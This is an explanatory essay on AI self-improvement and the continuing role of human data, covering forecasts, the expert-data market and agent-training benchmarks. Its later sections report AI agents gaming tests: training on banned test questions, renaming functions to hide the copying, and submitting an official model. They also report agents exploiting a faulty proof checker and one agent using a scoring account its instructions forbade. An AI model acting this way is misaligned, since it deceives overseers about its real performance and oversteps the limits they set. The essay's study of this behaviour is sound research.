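Chance alone can mislead a system that judges its own improvements. Suppose it tries 100 changes that do nothing, and tests each on a fresh set of 1,000 problems that it normally solves half the time. The luckiest change will appear to raise its score by about four percentage points. If the system adopts that change and repeats the process, it will record steady progress without improving. A second test on new problems would expose the mistake, but reliably detecting a real gain of one point takes about 40,000 problems for each version. A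 mature field mostly produces small gains, so tests need more problems as progress gets harder.

A stronger system is also better at finding faults in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a pattern among groups of agents that have a goal, an automated evaluator and a lot of computing power. When ordinary methods fail, the agents coordinate, look for other ways to score well and sometimes find one the evaluator can't detect. Hugging Face and METR reported on incidents of this kind in 2026.

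Developers could use AI to create new tests as fast as systems master the old ones, for example by having one model set problems for another or by making systems compete. They could also judge systems by open-ended achievements such as new scientific results, which are harder to fake but rare, so a system would learn slowly from them. AI agents might also police one another. In the simulated mathematics conference where agents exploited a faulty proof checker, the researchers thought that the agents who protested could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a person. This would work only as long as the policing agents couldn't be persuaded to join the cheating.

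If testing can't keep up, the loop may stall, which would at least be safe. Or it may keep producing systems that get better at passing tests but worse at what people wanted, and nobody could distinguish this from real improvement by the scores alone.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Eth and Davidson, who give the shortest forecast, think that AI systems able to do all AI research might create far more capable ones within months, even with no new chips. One reason is that as soon as the first artificial researcher became available, a developer could run many more copies than there are leading human researchers. Even if $r$ were below 1, progress would therefore jump at the start and slow down only later.

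Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, though they don't give a date for superintelligence. On the earlier rough comparison, their standard for superintelligence equals at least 100,000 experts working at normal speed. At that rate of growth, a developer that could run 1,000 expert-level systems could run 100,000 two years later, without any new human data. But identical systems tend to make identical mistakes, so 100,000 of them would probably be worth much less than 100,000 independent experts.

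They use a similar calculation to answer the objection that research gets harder. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. With tenfold growth a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money in about 15 months. This covers only the thinking. Factories and experiments would still take time.

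Other forecasts are about whether AI research will speed up at all. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and successful forecasters 8%, that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because a system could build its successor without doing so faster than people.

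Anthropic thinks the trend is unlikely to stall because it has shown no sign of flattening. That is weak evidence, since growth that will later level off looks much like exponential growth early on.

The forecasts differ partly because they treat data differently.

| Work | Expected course | Role of data |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Possibly months from automated research to far more capable AI | Part of software, so AI researchers can improve it |
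| Genewein and colleagues | No date, but continued acceleration is possible | A shortage may slow progress but need not stop it |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No self-sustaining acceleration yet, but possible soon | A possible bottleneck that AI may help to relieve |
| Reed | No quick step from automated research to general superintelligence | New problems have to come from work in the world |

A forecast of months is plausible only if AI systems can produce and reliably check the data they need inside a data centre. If they have to learn from patients, customers or laboratory experiments, even a very large number of them will spend much of their time waiting for results.

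## Would a system beyond AGI still use human data?

A system beyond AGI would probably still use human data, but for fewer purposes than today's models do. It might have no use for more worked algebra problems. But even a system far more capable than any person couldn't work out from first principles who won last week's election, or whether a particular patient would accept a risky operation to gain another year of life.

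### What one more example is worth

For a developer with a limited budget, it isn't enough that data is useful. It has to improve the next model by more than anything else the same money could buy. For a small extra purchase from source $i$, let $\Delta Q_i$ be the improvement and $\Delta C_i$ the cost. The developer should keep buying from that source while

$$\frac{\Delta Q_i}{\Delta C_i} > \frac{\Delta Q_j}{\Delta C_j}\quad\text{for every alternative } j.$$

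An AI system building its own successor on a limited budget would face the same choice.

Human experts are becoming more expensive relative to automated substitutes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an automated substitute for an expert that costs $100 an hour today would cost about $6 an hour in two years. If a human expert still cost $100 an hour, an hour of their time would have to add about 16 times as much value as an hour of the substitute to be worth buying.

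But human work can also make computation more valuable. Suppose a lawyer charges a total of $500 for five hours of work. If she spends that time writing one sample answer, the developer gets one example for a model to imitate. If she instead writes a hard problem and a marking scheme, a model can attempt the problem 10,000 times, and her fee works out to five cents an attempt. As computation gets cheaper, developers may therefore buy more of her marking schemes and stop buying her answers.

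A capable system could rediscover much of mathematics and measure the melting point of tin for itself, but looking up what people have already recorded takes almost no effort. It could not recover the rulings of a medieval court or the vocabulary of Basque by experiment. Licence fees could make recent writing less attractive to use, but most older writing would remain worth consulting.

It is less certain that human data would remain worth training on. Genewein and colleagues note that the assumptions a model absorbs from its data help it learn efficiently at first but can limit how good it eventually becomes. This is the best argument for using human data early and then dropping it, as DeepMind did with human games after the first AlphaGo. If the abstraction barrier is real, a developer might train a successor on less human writing and let it look up facts. Nobody has shown that this would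 work outside a few narrow domains.

Demonstrations of skill are the easiest kind of human data to replace, at least where a system can practise safely and check the result. Genewein and colleagues cite DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from its own attempts at a very large set of automatically generated tasks. Silver and Sutton's prediction that agents will learn mostly from experience is most plausible for skills like these. Demonstrations should keep their value longer in surgery, where learning by trial and error would harm patients.

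A test can replace human judgements of quality when it can determine the answer. An instrument can show whether a bridge will hold a lorry, but whether a joke is funny depends on the people who hear it.

Facts about people and current events go out of date, so a system would need a continuing supply of new data. Researchers have begun to simulate societies with AI agents in place of people, but these simulations can't show what real people did recently. A system could instead observe the world through cameras and public records, but much of what it recorded would still be human data.

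### What developers pay experts for

Developers are paying much more for human expertise than a year ago. Public figures for the whole market are hard to find, so the best available guide is Mercor, a large supplier. It hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to help train and test models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

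Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to a report by The Information on a financial document, relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of the revenue came from companies that develop foundation models. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

The article also reports that first-half revenue was up 70% on a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. That would mean revenue was about $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second, a fall of at least 30%. One of the comparisons is probably wrong, but revenue clearly grew in 2026 either way.

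Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which came to roughly $2.3 million a day in the first half of 2026. In February, Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) put the payments at over $1.5 million a day, citing Business Insider. Mercor then had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned up to $100 an hour.

Developers clearly aren't buying this data for its volume. At June's rate, the contractors' share would pay for about 13 million hours of work a year at $100 an hour. If the contractors typed 40 words a minute the whole time, they would produce about 40 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of Qwen3's training set. Developers would be paying about five cents a token.

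One thing human specialists provide is a more precise standard of good work. Mercor (2026) describes the problem of "scattergunning", in which a model gives several answers so that one might match the marking scheme. A banker would normally choose between a valuation based on the median and one based on the mean, rather than submit both. Mercor had specialists audit its test tasks to make sure that each had a clear answer, and introduced a new judge model that gives no credit for scattered answers. The judge model applies the standard the specialists set for professional work at scale.

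Mercor is also investing in a possible replacement for human feedback. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement-learning environments, simulated software in which agents can practise. People still have to decide what happens in such an environment and what counts as success, but agents can make a very large number of attempts in a single environment.

In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in this being true. Mercor's revenue so far fits the claim, but it would also rise if developers had more money to spend. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion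 as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is also seeking customers among Chinese developers.

Foody has also said that experts will teach an agent a piece of work once so that it can do it a million times. If that's right, each lesson sells only once, and demand will last only as long as there are new lessons to teach. There still seem to be plenty, since the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scores 71.6% on a test of specialised professional charts in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. But Surge AI also sells training data, so it benefits from tests that models haven't mastered.

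### Recording people at work

Meta gets some demonstrations more cheaply by recording its own staff. In April 2026 it told US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train ai*, citing Reuters). eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* explains that Meta's models write well but struggle to use things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

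Meta already pays these employees, so recording their mouse movements and keystrokes adds little expense beyond the software, though it loses the company some goodwill. Employees can't opt out, according to EMARKETER's *Meta turns employee behavioral data into a competitive AI resource*, and some reacted to the announcement with crying and angry emojis. According to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, Meta says the data is only for training AI and not for performance reviews.

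A recording shows what someone did but often leaves out why. Suppose an employee phones a supplier, learns that an unusual invoice is genuine and clicks "approve". The software records only the click. A model trained on many such recordings may learn to approve unusual invoices, and then treat its own approval as evidence that the invoice was genuine. Genewein and colleagues list this self-delusion among the known problems of learning to act from records of other people's actions. Letting the model act for itself and see the consequences would help, or asking the employee for a reason.

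The recordings may also become less useful if the programme succeeds. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, that describes a future where agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Recordings would then mostly show employees judging agents' work and would rarely show them doing the original tasks. At least in this case, success would change the kind of human data available but would not end the supply.

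### What agents choose when they train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents do when they choose the data themselves. Each agent had ten hours to improve a small pretrained model's score on a test, using one powerful chip and internet access. The agents got no training data or starter code. The four models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

The agents mostly looked for existing public datasets and trained the small models to imitate the examples. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 assembled about 203,000 programming examples, ran out of time on the first attempt, cut the set to 20,000, and then tried 30,000. The small model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and the agent's use of Claude cost $4.62. Agents sometimes wrote the data themselves. For a test of health advice, Opus 4.5 invented questions from patients with headaches and wrote suitable answers.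 Only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning, always after first training the model to imitate examples.

These choices aren't clear evidence in favor of human data. Public collections often contain model-written examples, and ten hours is too short to gather much experience. The agents were also much stronger than the models they trained, so training on any examples they wrote was a form of distillation. An agent building its own successor would not have that advantage.

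The best agent in the original test, Claude Opus 4.6, scored a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' official versions of the models. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the researchers put a few examples in the prompt. Much of the early gain therefore probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent.

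Newer agents are considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which uses the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

| Test | Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
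| Programming | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The agents clearly beat the official versions only at function calling, a narrow skill with exact answers. They do badly at creative writing, where quality is a matter of taste, but relative to the official score they do even worse at competition mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. So a lack of human judgement can't explain the whole gap. The comparison also favours the agents, because each of their models had to do well on only one test, while the official versions have to do many things.

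TrainExplorer offers some evidence that recorded human knowledge still helps. Its agents plan their training with a library drawn from more than 300 research papers. In a test on one small model, the full system scored 37.8%, but only 32.5% without the planning stage that uses the library. AI agents often keep adjusting their first idea, and the library also helped with this problem. TrainExplorer switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code using the same underlying model.

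Model-written data can also help a lot. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes ANDES, a tool that finds a model's weaknesses and generates data to address them. In TrainExplorer's comparison, GLM-4.7 scores 33.4% with ANDES. It scored 7.5% with general-purpose software in the original test, though other differences between the set-ups may explain part of the gain.

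Some agents cheated. Although the instructions banned training on the test questions, Rank and colleagues' automated judge flagged 23 violations by five agents. One MiniMax agent loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times. Opus 4.6, the best performer, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. Kimi K2.5 abandoned training in one run and submitted the official version of the model. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score.

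The blogger thinkingaides, in *To Train or To Game*, blames the design of the test, which sets a narrow goal and punishes cheating only afterwards. The criticism is fair, but a developer who told an agent to raise a score and checked only the score would create the same problem. Under the cost-and-gain rule, the leaked test questions are the best data available because they cost nothing and raise the score a lot. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on how well someone chooses the measure of improvement.

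### Could a system predict what people would say?

Whether a town should replace a car park with a playground depends on what its residents want, unlike the validity of a proof, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This is the main reason to think of human data as a lasting source of values and preferences, however capable AI becomes.

One reply is that a capable system could predict people's answers without asking them. People often do this for one another, and a system that had studied millions of past decisions might do it better than any of us. Developers already use reward models as crude predictors of human judgement.

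But prediction only makes human data go further. The system still has to learn from somebody's past judgements, and it can matter a lot whose they are, as Microsoft found with Copilot's users. The predictions also become less reliable when a system searches for whatever scores best, as happened with Meta's version 12. And people may not have a view on a new question until they have talked about it. If they talk about it with the system, it could influence the answer it was supposed to predict.

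People can check a predictor by reviewing a few hundred cases. Suppose it disagrees with people 1% of the time. The chance of finding no disagreement in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So if people review about 300 cases and agree with every prediction, the developer can be fairly confident that the predictor disagrees with people less than 1% of the time. At six minutes a case and $100 an hour, the review would cost about $3,000. It would have to be repeated when the system or people's views changed, but it would be well worth the cost under the cost-and-gain rule.

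Sampling also eases the shortage of people's time for evaluation, because they need to review only a few hundred decisions out of millions. It doesn't help if they can't understand the decisions. The residents can say whether they want a playground, but they may be unable to judge a thousand-page plan for the region's economy, and their approval would then be weak evidence that the plan served them. They could still judge some of its consequences if they were willing to wait for them.

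Even if a system could forecast an election exactly, most people would still want to hold the election, because voting gives them the authority to decide as well as revealing what they think. This is a reason why AI systems should keep consulting people, but it doesn't show that they will. A system could keep acting on old predictions without consulting anyone, and might still work well by its own measure.

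### Would a system look for human data by itself?

Almost everything known about the use of human data concerns cases where developers chose what their models would learn from, by hiring experts, recording employees or keeping conversations. There is very little evidence of what data a system would gather if nobody had told it to build or improve a model.

PostTrainBench comes closest, since its agents chose their own data, but people set the goal and the deadline. The agents were also instructed never to ask the user for feedback, so the test can't show whether they would have consulted a person. An agent with a budget and more freedom could presumably hire experts through the same companies that developers use, but no one knows whether it would see any reason to.

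One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, did get data in a way its instructions prohibited. It had access to an OpenAI account for scoring answers, and acknowledged early on that it wasn't allowed to use the account to generate training data. After hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see, which would make this a lapse of memory more than a decision to break the rule. The agent was also still working on its assigned task, and the data was another model's writing, not a person's.
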